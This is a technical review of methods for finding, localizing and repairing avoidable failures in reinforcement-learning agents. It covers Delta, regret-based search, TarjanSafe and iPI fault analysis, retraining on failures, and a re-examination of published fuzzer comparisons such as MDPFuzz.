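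2. Train a new agent, called the challenger, on these recordings alone, without running the simulator. This is known as offline reinforcement learning.
3. Search for two more hours for starts where the challenger earns a higher total reward than the tested agent, and report each one as an "optimality bug".

He and colleagues tried three training methods. BCQ, which led to the most reports, restricts the challenger to actions similar to those in the recordings. The challenger can still do better than the tested agent by combining good parts of different runs.

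The search in the third stage favours starts that are unfamiliar, starts where the two agents visit different states, and starts where the challenger has a large advantage. It measures the advantage as

A = exp(challenger's reward − tested agent's reward).

If both agents do equally badly, A is 1 however low their rewards are, so this part of the score doesn't draw the search towards unsolvable starts, as it would in a fuzzer that looks for low reward. But the exponential exaggerates large gaps between the agents. A lead of 10 points makes A about 22,000, so a few starts can dominate the search unless the program limits the score.

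Delta's tests covered five standard control tasks. In Acrobot the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, in Hopper it controls a one-legged robot, and in Walker2D it controls a two-legged robot.

| Task | Tested agent's average reward | Challenger's average reward | Starts reported by Delta | Starts reported by the best other search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 72 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 1,959 |
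| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 3,869 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,261 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,150 |

Delta reported an average of 2,518 starts per task. On average, this was 50.2% more than the best other search on each task. All the searches used the same challenger, so the gain comes from a better choice of starts.

A reference agent doesn't need to be better overall than the tested agent to be useful. In Acrobot, the challenger had a lower average reward than the tested agent, yet this task produced the most reports. If nothing happens by chance, as He and colleagues assume, a single run in which the reference agent earns more from the same starting state proves that the tested agent could have earned more from there.

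### A lower reward is not a failure

Delta's default threshold is zero, so it reports a start however small the challenger's advantage is. In all their experiments, He and colleagues kept this default. The meaning of a report therefore depends on the task.

In CartPole, the agent earns a point for each step up to 500, and a run ends early only if the pole tilts or the cart moves too far. He and colleagues count both as failures, so every CartPole report is an avoidable failure. In MountainCar, the agent loses a point for each step until it reaches the hilltop. An agent that takes 131 steps counts as having a bug if the challenger takes 130, although both are well within the 200-step limit.

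In Hopper and Walker2D, the reward also depends on speed and on how much force the motors use, so two agents rarely get exactly the same reward. If two agents are equally good but slightly different, each might get a higher reward than the other on about half the starts. Delta would then report about half the starts as bugs, whichever agent was under test, and most of these reports would be trivial, though correct.

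The counts don't separate runs that failed from runs that only earned less. A higher threshold would remove trivial differences in reward, but even a large difference may only mean that one robot walks faster than the other. A tester who cares about failures should therefore report a start only if the tested agent meets the failure condition and the challenger doesn't.

He and colleagues also argue that a challenger's failure to beat the tested agent confirms that the agent is close to optimal. This doesn't follow, because the challenger learned only from the tested agent's runs. If the tested agent never tried the manoeuvre that would have saved it, the challenger has no example of it to learn from and will probably fail too. Elsewhere they describe their bug counts more cautiously, as a lower bound.

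### Delta in random environments

For tasks with random events, He and colleagues run each agent five times from each start. They report a bug if the challenger's rewards are significantly higher at the 5% level in a Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by ranking all their results together. In a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, they reported bugs at 88 starts using Delta, compared with 32 using the best other search.

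Some of those 88 may be false alarms. With five runs per agent, two equally good agents pass the test by chance on up to 4.8% of starts. If the search tried 1,000 starts where the agents were equally good, it would report up to about 48 of them. He and colleagues don't say how many starts they tried or describe a correction for false alarms.

The test can also favour the less reliable agent. Suppose the tested agent never falls and always earns 3,000 points from some start, while the challenger earns 3,100 in nine runs out of ten and falls over in the tenth. The challenger has a 59% chance of getting through its five runs without a fall, in which case Delta would report a bug in the tested agent.

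### Choosing tests with a set of agents

Betten and colleagues use a set of agents to build tests that developers can reuse on new agents. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, takes candidate tests from any search method, scores each by the share of policies that fail it, and drops those that no policy passes. It also calculates how much the policies' observations differ and how confident the policies are about their first action, and uses these two numbers to assign the test to a cell of a grid. The grid keeps the tests varied, as in quality-diversity search, but each cell keeps the hardest test confirmed to be solvable instead of the worst run.

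Betten and colleagues tried this on simplified versions of four Atari games. They trained more than 100 policies for each game and kept the strongest, using 15 to select tests and 20 others to measure how hard those tests were. A policy failed a test if the game ended within ten steps. For the results below, the candidate tests were failures that the fuzzer MDPFuzz had found for a single policy.

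| Game | Failures that some policy in the set could avoid | Failure rate of the 20 other policies, tests chosen with one policy | Increase when 15 policies chose the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74.3% | 42.1% | about 5 points |
| Breakout | 62.6% | 23.5% | about 17 points |
| Seaquest | 89.0% | 49.8% | about 10 points |
| Space Invaders | 38.3% | 87.7% | about 6 points |

Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the unconfirmed tests are unsolvable. The evidence for this is much stronger in Breakout than in Space Invaders. Most other policies pass a typical solvable test in Breakout, so a test that all 15 fail probably has no solution. In Space Invaders, 87.7% of the other policies fail even when the test is solvable. If they failed independently at that rate, all 15 would fail about 14% of solvable tests, and shared weaknesses would raise that figure. Some of the unconfirmed tests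 in Space Invaders are therefore probably solvable but hard.

A tester could settle many of these cases by search, because the tests last only ten steps and a fixed key determines all random events. Breakout has three actions, so each test has 59,049 possible action sequences, few enough for a computer to try them all.

Larger sets of policies produced harder tests, but with diminishing returns. The highest possible difficulty with m policies is (m − 1)/m, which is 80% for 5 policies, 93% for 15 and 95% for 20. The computation needed to run the policies grows in proportion to m.

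The grid also prevented the tests from depending on a single unusual policy. When Betten and colleagues selected the 2,500 hardest tests in Asterix without the grid, the other policies failed 95% of the time, and one policy accounted for 91% of the passes. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly across the policies.

### Regret

Differential testing treats each start as a pass or a fail. Regret, the gap between the best possible reward from a start and the tested agent's reward, also measures how much better the agent could have done. In practice, testers use the best known agent's reward instead of the best possible reward. If every failed run earns the same reward, regret is zero at an unsolvable start, because the best policy does no better than the tested one. High regret is therefore a better search target than low reward.

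If some failures receive more reward than others, regret can be positive even when failure is unavoidable. Suppose a car can't avoid hitting a wall, but could brake and hit it at 20 km/h instead of 40. If the penalty increases with the speed of impact, a policy that doesn't brake makes an error and has positive regret, even though no policy could have prevented the crash.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) used regret to generate training environments. Some earlier methods trained an adversary to build environments that minimized the agent's reward. In a maze task, such an adversary learned to build mazes in which the agent couldn't reach the goal, and the agent learned nothing useful from them.

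The PAIRED method trains three learners together: the protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants to improve; the antagonist, which is a second agent; and the adversary, which builds the mazes. The adversary and the antagonist get more reward when the antagonist beats the protagonist by a wider margin. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, since both agents fail, so training pushes the adversary to build mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes.

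Dennis and colleagues also proved that minimizing the worst regret produces a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. Such a policy has to exist, and the gap between the lowest reward for a success and the highest reward for a failure must be larger than the range of rewards within either group. Suppose successes earn 90 to 100 points and failures earn 0 to 20. A policy that fails at a solvable start has a regret of at least 70 there, while a policy that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret above 20. Any policy that minimizes the worst regret must therefore succeed at every solvable start.

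The proof uses true regret, which PAIRED only estimates. A solvable maze that neither agent can solve scores zero, just like an impossible one. Chance can also inflate the estimate, because PAIRED runs both agents several times in each maze and subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's highest. In the two-lane example, suppose each agent runs four times and gets one point for each success. The antagonist's highest reward is 1 unless it fails all four runs, so it averages 0.94. The protagonist's average reward is 0.5, so the estimated regret averages 0.44, although neither agent could do any better.

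### Estimating regret without a second agent

Later training methods often estimate regret from the agent's own results. They use V(s), the agent's prediction of the reward it will earn from state s onwards. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes two such estimates.

Positive value loss measures how often, and by how much, a run goes better than the agent predicted. If δₖ is the prediction error at step k, and γλ is a factor that gives later errors less weight, the estimate for a run of T steps is

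(1/T) × sum over t of max(sum over k ≥ t of (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0).

This estimate is highly biased because it depends on what the agent currently does and expects. A level that the agent always fails, and expects to fail, scores zero even if another agent would find it easy.

The other estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the agent's predictions with Rmax, the highest reward it has ever earned on the level:

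(1/T) × sum over t of (Rmax − V(sₜ)).

If the agent once earned 0.9 on a level and now predicts 0.4 throughout the run, the estimate is the difference, 0.5. The method uses the agent's own past success in place of a reference agent, so it has no reference for a level the agent has never solved.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked how well these estimates work. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal using a laser scanner, then collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was so noisy that it gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. Training methods that rely on these estimates therefore waste much of their time on levels the agent can already solve.

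Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicts poorly because it sees so little of its surroundings. Choosing levels by regret worked well in tasks simple enough for true regret to be calculated, so the problem is the regret estimates rather than the use of regret to choose levels.

A score called learnability replaces the estimates. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, so it is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. Choosing training levels by learnability worked better than the older methods on four sets of tasks.

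Learnability is much less suitable for finding failures. If an agent always fails from a solvable start, it has a serious bug, but the start scores zero, the same as an unsolvable one. The two-lane example gets the highest possible score, although no policy can do better there.

For testing, Rutherford and colleagues instead draw 10,000 random levels that are known to be solvable and run the agent ten times on each. They then rerun the agent on the levels with the worst results and report only the success rate from the new runs. The second round is necessary because an agent can do badly on some levels just by chance. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time on every level. It will fail at least four of its ten runs on about 128 of the 10,000 levels, so the worst 1% will appear to have a failure rate of 40% or more. New runs on the same levels would show a failure rate of about 10%.

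## Finding the faulty decision and retraining the agent

An engineer can know that a failure was avoidable without knowing which decision to change, because a state can be a policy bug even if the agent acts well there. In an example from *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a driving agent stops at 17 red lights before it decides to drive too fast, and none of those stops causes the failure.

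Jain and colleagues therefore look for faults. They use the worst-case definition, in which a state is safe if some policy is certain to avoid failure from it, and unsafe otherwise. A fault is a decision that the agent makes in a safe state and that could lead to an unsafe one.

### Walking back from a crash

One of their test tasks involves a lorry on a straight line that must not drive past the end. In a simplified version, the lorry raises its speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one at each step, then moves that many squares. A lorry at speed v that brakes at every step still covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 squares. A state is therefore safe if at least that many squares remain. Here is an invented run:

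| Decision | Action | Squares left afterwards | Speed afterwards | Squares needed to stop | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20 | 1 | 0 | safe |
| 1 | speed up | 18 | 2 | 1 | safe |
| 2 | speed up | 15 | 3 | 3 | safe |
| 3 | speed up | 11 | 4 | 6 | safe |
| 4 | keep speed | 7 | 4 | 6 | safe |
| 5 | keep speed | 3 | 4 | 6 | unsafe |
| 6 | slow down | 0 | 3 | 3 | unsafe |
| 7 | slow down | past the end | 2 | – | failed |

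The tester works backwards from the crash. Before decision 7, the lorry has no squares left and will move at least two more, so nothing can save it. Before decision 6, it has 3 squares left and needs 6, so it can't be saved there either. Before decision 5, it has 7 squares left and needs 6, so that state is safe and decision 5 is the fault. Decisions 6 and 7 came just before the crash, but they were the best ones available.

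If nothing happens by chance, a tester working backward from the failure can stop at the first safe state, because every earlier state must be safe too. A failed run therefore contains exactly one fault if it started in a safe state and none if it started in an unsafe one, so the same procedure also identifies the unsolvable starts.

When outcomes depend on chance, a run can contain several faults. Suppose an agent overtakes on two blind bends, meets nobody on the first and hits a lorry on the second. Both decisions are faults if each could have led to an unavoidable crash. The definition ignores how likely the bad outcome is. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of an agent that may have to cross a road to reach its goal, despite the risk of a meteorite strike.

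A fault is also only the last point at which the agent could certainly have avoided failure. The lorry didn't need to reach speed 4 so close to the end, and an engineer might prefer to correct decision 3, even though it isn't a fault.

### How TarjanSafe checks a state

Most tasks have no formula for the stopping distance, so a program has to search for a safe policy. The most effective program that Jain and colleagues tried was their own, TarjanSafe. It checks a state as follows:

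1. If the state meets the failure condition or already has the label "unsafe", the answer is unsafe. If it is a goal or has the label "safe", the answer is safe.
2. Otherwise, try the possible actions one at a time, and check every possible outcome of each action in the same way.
3. If an outcome is unsafe, move on to the next action. If every action has an unsafe outcome, label the state unsafe.
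4. If an outcome is a state that the program is still checking, the agent has gone round in a loop. Accept the loop for now, because an agent that circles forever without failing is safe.

The program accepts a loop only provisionally, because a state in it may later turn out to be unsafe. It uses Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm to find groups of states that can all reach one another, and it labels the state where it entered a group as safe only after checking the whole group.

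Before decision 5, for example, speeding up and keeping speed both lead to unsafe states. Slowing down leaves the lorry with 4 squares and a speed of 3. If it keeps braking, it stops with one square left and can stay there forever. This is a loop, so the state before decision 5 is safe. Working backwards saves effort here because the program has already labelled the outcome of keeping speed as unsafe.

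A lorry that never moves again is safe but useless, so a tester may also count a missed deadline as a failure. The tester then has to include the remaining time in the state. This means no state repeats during a run, so the program can no longer use loops to finish quickly, as it often could before.

### Allowing only a few departures

To check whether a safe policy exists within r departures from the agent's own decisions, Jain and colleagues calculate a cost J(s) for each state:

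J(s) = min over actions a of [c(s, a) + max over possible outcomes s′ of J(s′)].

Here c(s, a) is 0 if a is the agent's own choice and 1 otherwise. J is 0 at a goal and r + 1 in a failed state. A safe policy within the limit exists exactly when J(s) is at most r. The calculation has to start with J = 0 everywhere except in failed states, because loops where c is always 0 allow several solutions and only the smallest is correct.

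Slowing down before decision 5 is one departure. If the agent would then brake to a stop and stay there on its own, J is 1, and correcting one decision prevents the crash. If the agent would start towards the end again whenever it stopped, the safe policy might have to overrule it forever. In that case, the state would be a bug that no fixed number of corrections could repair.

When a safe policy existed, TarjanSafe usually found one faster without a limit on departures, even though a limited search considers fewer alternatives. Without the limit, it could use loops that contained departures. The limited versions also missed many bugs. They were usually much faster at showing that no safe policy existed within the limit, but this is a weaker result, because two departures may work where one doesn't.

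### Results on planning tasks

The experiments covered tasks such as stacking blocks, solving sliding puzzles, moving aircraft parts and driving lorries, along with four control tasks that involve no chance. The program searched for failing runs by picking chance outcomes that brought the agent closer to failure. It found none in the block-stacking tasks. Jain and colleagues allowed 30 minutes to check each state, but almost all checks took a fraction of a second.

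TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and in almost all of those it found exactly one. In the control tasks, a run can't contain more than one. In the other tasks, a single fault means that the agent hadn't earlier taken an unnecessary risk without failing.

The remaining 14% are harder to interpret. Some of these runs may contain no fault because they started from an unsafe state. In others, the search may have reached its time or memory limit, so the agent could still be at fault.

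### A remedy for slow cases

In March 2026, Schmalz and Jain proved that TarjanSafe can take exponential time. Their example has a start, a series of layers with two states each, and a final state that leads back to the start. Each state has one action, which leads at random to one of the states in the next layer. Nothing can fail, so every state is safe. But every loop passes through the start, so TarjanSafe can't label any state as safe until it has finished with the start. Until then, it checks each state again for every path that leads there. With 30 layers, the task has 62 states and over a billion paths.

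Their alternative, iPI (improved policy iteration), avoids this repetition:

1. Fix an order in which to try the actions in each state, and start with the first action everywhere.
2. Follow these choices from the starting state through every possible outcome, but explore each state only once per pass.
3. If an action could lead to a state labelled unsafe, try the next action. If no action is left, label the current state unsafe.
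4. Repeat until a pass meets no unsafe state, which proves the start safe, or until the start itself becomes unsafe.

Each pass either settles the question or labels at least one more state as unsafe, so a task with n states needs at most n passes. The total time grows at most in proportion to b × m × n, where m is the number of state-action pairs and b is the largest number of outcomes an action can have. The example with 62 states needs only one pass.

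Working backwards from the failed states is faster still in theory, taking time proportional to the number of transitions, but it ran out of memory while listing those states. Some tasks had 80 variables, each with a range of up to 70, so the number of possible states was enormous.

On the tasks from the earlier experiments, iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe and classified almost every state as safe or unsafe within a second. Schmalz and Jain then added a version of Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between obstacles and returns to the left edge each time it reaches the right. iPI proved states safe faster than TarjanSafe, and its advantage grew exponentially as the problems became harder. The two programs were equally fast on unsafe states, because a state can often be proved unsafe without following every path.

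### The need for a model

All these programs need a list of every possible outcome of every action. Jain and colleagues used tasks written in JANI, a formal language for describing models that specify these outcomes. A driving simulator such as CARLA shows only one outcome at a time, so the tester can't list them all. The tester can't list all the actions either, because steering is continuous.

A tester with only a simulator can still narrow down where a fault occurred if the simulator can restore earlier states. The tester hands control to a reference agent at different points of the failed run. If the simulator is deterministic and the reference agent succeeds from the state before decision 40, the fault must be decision 40 or a later one. If the reference agent fails from the state before decision 45, the fault could still be decision 45 or a later one, because a better agent might have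 succeeded from that state.

*Ranking Policy Decisions*, by Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, takes another approach that needs no model. It ranks states by how much the agent's decision there matters, compared with a simple default action. The ranking can suggest where to look for the faulty decision, but a decision may rank high because it was right.

### Repairing the decisions found

Cascioli and colleagues use the faults to repair the agent directly. Their policies are ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. Each tree applies a series of tests to the state to reach a leaf, which holds a score for every action. The agent adds up each action's scores across all the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

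The repair changes the scores as little as possible while making the agent choose a different action in each faulty state. The new action may also be a fault, so the program tests the agent again, adds any new faults to the list and repeats the repair.

The table shows four of the results. A start counts as unsafe for the agent if any possible run from it ends in failure, however unlikely that run is.

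| Task | Unsafe starts before | Unsafe starts after | Runs that reached the goal before | Runs that reached the goal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 22.4% | 0% | 77.6% | 100% |
| Lorry on a long line | 100% | 1.2% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Lorry on an icy line | 100% | 100% | 88.2% | 90.9% |
| Stacking blocks | 1.3% | 0% | 91.8% | 37.3% |

On the icy line, the lorry can always slip past its packages, so no policy is safe. The repair corrected 23 faults there, but the share of unsafe starts can't show any improvement.

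In the block-stacking task, the agent became safer but reached its goal much less often, because the repaired policy kept looping. Cascioli and colleagues call this the only kind of task where greater safety reduced the success rate, but their results also show a smaller drop in another icy-road task, from 17.2% to 13.8%.

The table's results for the car and lorry tasks come from 10,000 starts that were not used for the repair. When a repair changed the agent's choice only in the exact states where faults had been found, the share of unsafe starts in the car-following task stayed at 22.4%. The normal repair worked much better because many states share a leaf, so changing one leaf also corrects similar decisions in other states.

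Changing any weight in a neural network can affect the agent's decisions in many unrelated states, so it is hard to correct one decision without changing others. Engineers usually retrain the network instead.

### What retraining can prove

Retraining continues the agent's training with extra weight on situations where it failed. If nothing happens by chance and the retrained agent succeeds from a starting point where it used to fail, the earlier failure was avoidable, and the retrained agent can serve as a reference agent for its older version. If chance plays a part, the tester has to compare the two versions' failure rates over many new runs.

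To prove that old failures were avoidable, the tester needs to rerun the retrained agent from the same starting states. A lower total number of failures shows that the agent has improved somewhere, but not which of the old failures it could have avoided.

If the agent doesn't improve, the failures may still have been avoidable. The training may have been too short, or the examples may not have shown the agent what to do instead. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) again tested Super Mario Bros. agents from points on a successful run, so success was always possible. Yet 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training did not make the agent safer in the third level and made it less safe in the fourth.

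They had more success with examples of good play. They collected successful runs, picked out the parts near the agent's failures, and gradually mixed these into its training. In the third level, the first round of repair cut the share of failed tests to almost zero, but the agent still earned little reward because it now failed at a place that none of the tests covered. In the fourth level, the first round corrected most of the old failures but made the agent less safe overall, because it caused new failures elsewhere. A second round removed nearly all of them.

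Unsolvable starts can waste a large part of the retraining. If a program keeps choosing starts where the agent still fails, the solvable ones gradually drop out as the agent learns, leaving the unsolvable ones.

### Repairing a walking robot

Kang and colleagues tested whether failures found by different search methods are useful for retraining. They ran each method on their BipedalWalker agent for 12 hours, retrained a copy of the agent on the failures, and ran the search for another 12 hours.

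Each copy learned from 10,000 recorded steps of failed runs and 90,000 steps of normal training. The program drew each step from a failed run ten times as often as a normal one, so about 53% of the steps it used came from failures. The failed runs contained examples of what went wrong but, unlike the successful runs that Tappler and colleagues used, no examples of what would have kept the robot upright.

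Kang and colleagues also ran every retrained copy on 1,000 random starts that they had kept separate. The original agent had failed on 16 of these. For each copy, they report how many starts it failed and how many of those failures were new, so readers can work out how many of the 16 old failures disappeared.

| Source of the failures used for retraining | Change in failures found by the same method | Change in failures found by random testing | Separate starts failed | Old failures corrected | New failures |
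|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | 26 | 10 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | 17 | 12 | 13 |
| Diffusion-based generation | −14.1% | +27.6% | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Quality-diversity search | −41.5% | +15.1% | 19 | 12 | 15 |

Retraining with quality-diversity search gave the largest improvement when the agent was tested again with the same search, which found 41.5% fewer failures. But random testing found 15.1% more failures in that agent than before retraining, and MDPFuzz found 30.7% more. A tester who repeated only the original search would have missed these increases.

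After the agent was retrained on CureFuzz's failures, random testing found 6,502 failures instead of 4,399, an increase of 47.8%. The random choice of starting states can't explain this, because the sampling error of such a count is only about 1.5%. Part of the increase could come from running more tests, since each test ends sooner when the agent falls sooner.

CureFuzz found 804 failures both before and after the retraining. All of them had passed the check with a reference agent, so they were avoidable even though the count did not fall. The count may also have stayed the same because the search had reached a limit, such as running out of starting states to change.

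Only the agent retrained on SeqDivFuzz's failures did better under all six search methods, with 2.0% to 79.5% fewer failures. The agents retrained on failures from MDPFuzz and random testing did better or about the same under five methods, but SeqDivFuzz found 105 and 98 failures in them, respectively, up from 85. With counts that small, either increase could be due to chance.

### Is 1.3% better than 1.6%?

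On the 1,000 separate starts, the two best agents failed 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original agent. For the agent retrained on MDPFuzz's failures, the difference comes from 12 corrected failures and 9 new ones. If retraining were equally likely to correct a failure or cause one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 66% of the time, so the improvement is well within sampling error.

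The worse results are also uncertain. Retraining on failures from random testing corrected 10 failures and caused 20, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. A 47.8% increase would raise the failure rate of the agent retrained on CureFuzz's failures from 1.6% to about 2.4%. That agent failed only 17 of the 1,000 starts, but a sample of this size can easily miss a change that large.

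A tester would need about 18,000 starts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 1.6% to 1.3%, assuming corrected and new failures occur in the same proportions as for MDPFuzz. Running them in this simulator would take about half an hour, since random testing ran about 445,000 tests in 12 hours in the main experiment.

Each retrained agent passed between 10 and 14 of the 16 starts that the original agent had failed. If the simulator gives the same result every time, the original agent's failures on the starts they passed were avoidable. The retrained agents' new failures were also avoidable, since the original agent had passed those starts.

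But the many changes in both directions cast doubt on the repair. From many of these starts, almost any small change to the network may alter the result. Retraining another copy on normal steps alone, with no examples of failure, would show how many failures appear and disappear anyway.

### Testing while the agent is still learning

Eniser and colleagues tested the agent throughout training in a 2025 workshop study. Before training began, their program prepared 500 or 1,000 pairs of starts, each with one easier and one harder start. After every 2% of the training, it compared the agent's rewards on each pair. If the agent did worse on the easier start, the program added that start to a collection of bugs. A start could be added several times, which made it more likely to be chosen later.

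Each new training run began either from a normal start or from one in the collection. The probability of using the collection was

p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, after dividing all rewards by the highest one, and α sets the upper limit. If three runs earned 80, 100 and 90 points, the changes would be 0.2 and 0.1, so Δ would be 0.15. With α = 0.5, about 43% of new runs would begin from a bug. When rewards varied more, the program used normal starts more often so that the agent would not forget how to handle them.

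Eniser and colleagues trained agents five times with each method on six tasks, and compared agents that earned similar rewards. The new method clearly reduced the number of bugs in LunarLander and a simplified motorway task. It helped slightly in two grid games, and results were mixed in BipedalWalker and a junction-crossing task. But it produced high-reward agents somewhat less often than ordinary training did.

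They suspect that the method works poorly when training is unstable, because an agent that practises on bugs may forget how to handle normal starts. If a task has few bugs, the agent may also learn those particular situations too closely. In one of the grid games, they lowered α to 0.35 for this reason.

The comparison favours the new method because the program counted bugs on the same pairs that supplied its extra training starts. An agent could improve on those starts without getting better at similar ones. A fairer test would count bugs on new pairs, much as Cascioli and colleagues did with separate starts. It would also count actual failures as well as lower rewards.

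## Which search methods find real defects

Researchers who introduce a search method usually report that it beats the alternatives, but several of these advantages shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments. In one case, the software had failed to register most of the collisions that random testing caused.

### The original results for MDPFuzz

In 2022, Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five trained models. On average over three runs, it found 162 crashes by a reinforcement-learning driver in CARLA and 88 by a driver trained by imitation. It also found an average of 136 collisions between aircraft steered by a network meant to keep them apart, 124 falls in BipedalWalker, and 81 collisions in Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without touching each other.

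Pang and colleagues did not run random testing for the same 12 hours. Their main claim was about the coverage model, the pair of Gaussian mixtures that MDPFuzz uses to recognize unfamiliar runs. The fuzzer found fewer crashes without it. On the aircraft network, the versions with and without the model found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. The version without it then soon ran out of starting states to change, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours.

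### Repeating the MDPFuzz experiments

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) examined the original code and found errors that affected this comparison. The code included a version without the coverage model for only one task, BipedalWalker, and that version still calculated the coverage of every run before ignoring it, which slowed it down. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original experiments slowed the simpler version in the same way on the other tasks.

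In Coop Navi, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the stored state changed as the game ran. By the end of a run, it had become the final state, and later tests began from games that were already over.

Mazouni and Gotlieb corrected the errors and ran both versions three times on four tasks. The simpler version found more failures on every task except CARLA. When they left the Coop Navi errors in place, the full version found more failures there too, as it had in 2022, so the original experiments probably contained the errors.

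The simpler version did better partly because it was faster. Outside CARLA, it generally ran the same number of tests in less than half the time the full version needed. To compare only the choice of tests, Mazouni and Gotlieb reimplemented both versions and gave each 5,000 tests. They used the four original tasks plus CartPole, LunarLander and a taxi-driving game.

With the same number of tests, the simpler version found 175% more failures on the aircraft network and 33% more in CARLA. On the other five tasks, the two versions found similar numbers of failures. The coverage model therefore did not lead to better tests, and it more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow. Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried 20 combinations of its main settings and found none that justified using it.

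The two CARLA results conflict, since the full version won with the original code and lost with the new code. Each result comes from only three runs per version. The original code also differs from the published method, for example by capping each fraction in the density formula at 1.

Both versions found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks, so the rest of MDPFuzz's guidance helps. The exception was LunarLander, where the agent failed from only about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the agent from 4 million evenly spaced starts and found the failures concentrated in certain regions, especially one corner of the range. Neither version took advantage of this concentration, although a guided search should be able to.

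### Six methods, 12 hours each

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a broader comparison. They ran six methods for 12 hours on each of three benchmarks and repeated every experiment five times. They counted a failure only if their reference agent passed the same test. The table shows the average number of unique failures and the number of tests it took to find them.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
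|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 in 626,885 | 8,026 in 444,764 | 157 in 2,377 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 in 446,376 | 11,945 in 359,301 | 291 in 1,909 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 in 86,480 | 1,000 in 87,379 | 140 in 2,217 |
| Diffusion-based generation | 1,210 in 247,001 | 1,050 in 100,906 | 188 in 2,380 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 in 86,868 | 97 in 7,413 | 77 in 2,067 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 in 453,012 | 7,330 in 131,919 | 195 in 2,175 |

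MDPFuzz found the most failures on every benchmark, but the version tested was almost certainly not the one from 2022. Kang and colleagues say they chose an updated version because of the replication study, but they do not say whether it kept the coverage model. They describe its guidance as lightweight and driven by sensitivity, which fits the simpler version without that model.

MDPFuzz's speed also suggests that it ran without its coverage model in 2026. On BipedalWalker, it ran 81% as many tests as random testing. The coverage model more than doubles the running time, so with it MDPFuzz could hardly have run half as many tests as random testing. The winner in 2026 was therefore probably the version that Pang and colleagues had built only to show that the coverage model was useful.

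### Speed and aim

Failures found per hour equal tests per hour multiplied by the share of tests that reveal a failure, so a method can find more failures by running tests faster or by choosing tests more likely to reveal one. A tester can distinguish these two effects by comparing failures per hour with failures per 100 tests.

| Method | MountainCar: per hour | per 100 tests | BipedalWalker: per hour | per 100 tests | CARLA: per hour | per 100 tests |
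|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 478 | 0.91 | 669 | 1.81 | 13 | 6.6 |
| MDPFuzz | 488 | 1.31 | 995 | 3.32 | 24 | 15.2 |
| CureFuzz | 87 | 1.21 | 83 | 1.14 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Diffusion-based generation | 101 | 0.49 | 88 | 1.04 | 16 | 7.9 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 87 | 1.21 | 8 | 1.32 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Quality-diversity search | 455 | 1.20 | 611 | 5.56 | 16 | 9.0 |

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. Speed explains its lead over the slower searches, but not its lead over random testing, which ran more tests on all three benchmarks. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz ran 19% fewer tests than random testing, but each was 84% more likely to reveal a failure, so it found 49% more failures. On MountainCar, its tests were also more likely to reveal failures, but it ran so many fewer that it found only 2% more, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

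Quality-diversity search found the most failures per test on BipedalWalker, but each test took 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.12 for MDPFuzz and 0.10 for random testing. Most of that time was spent on the search itself, so the overhead would matter less with a slower simulator. If the overhead and failure rates stayed the same, quality-diversity search would overtake MDPFuzz in failures found per second once a random test took about 0.3 seconds.

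CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in BipedalWalker in each of the five repeats. The searches on that benchmark began with 1,000 starts, so CureFuzz probably drops each start once it has led to a failure. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of starts within four hours on MountainCar and within eight on BipedalWalker. The table's hourly figures for both methods are therefore lower than their rates while they were running, and more starts might have raised their totals.

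The CARLA results are much less certain. MDPFuzz found an average of 291 failures, but the relative standard deviation was 55%, so a typical repeat differed from the average by about 160. With only five repeats, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 90 to 490, and random testing's average of 157 lies well inside it. Diffusion-based generation had a smaller lead over random testing, with an average of 188 failures, but its relative standard deviation was only 9%, so there is better evidence that this lead is real.

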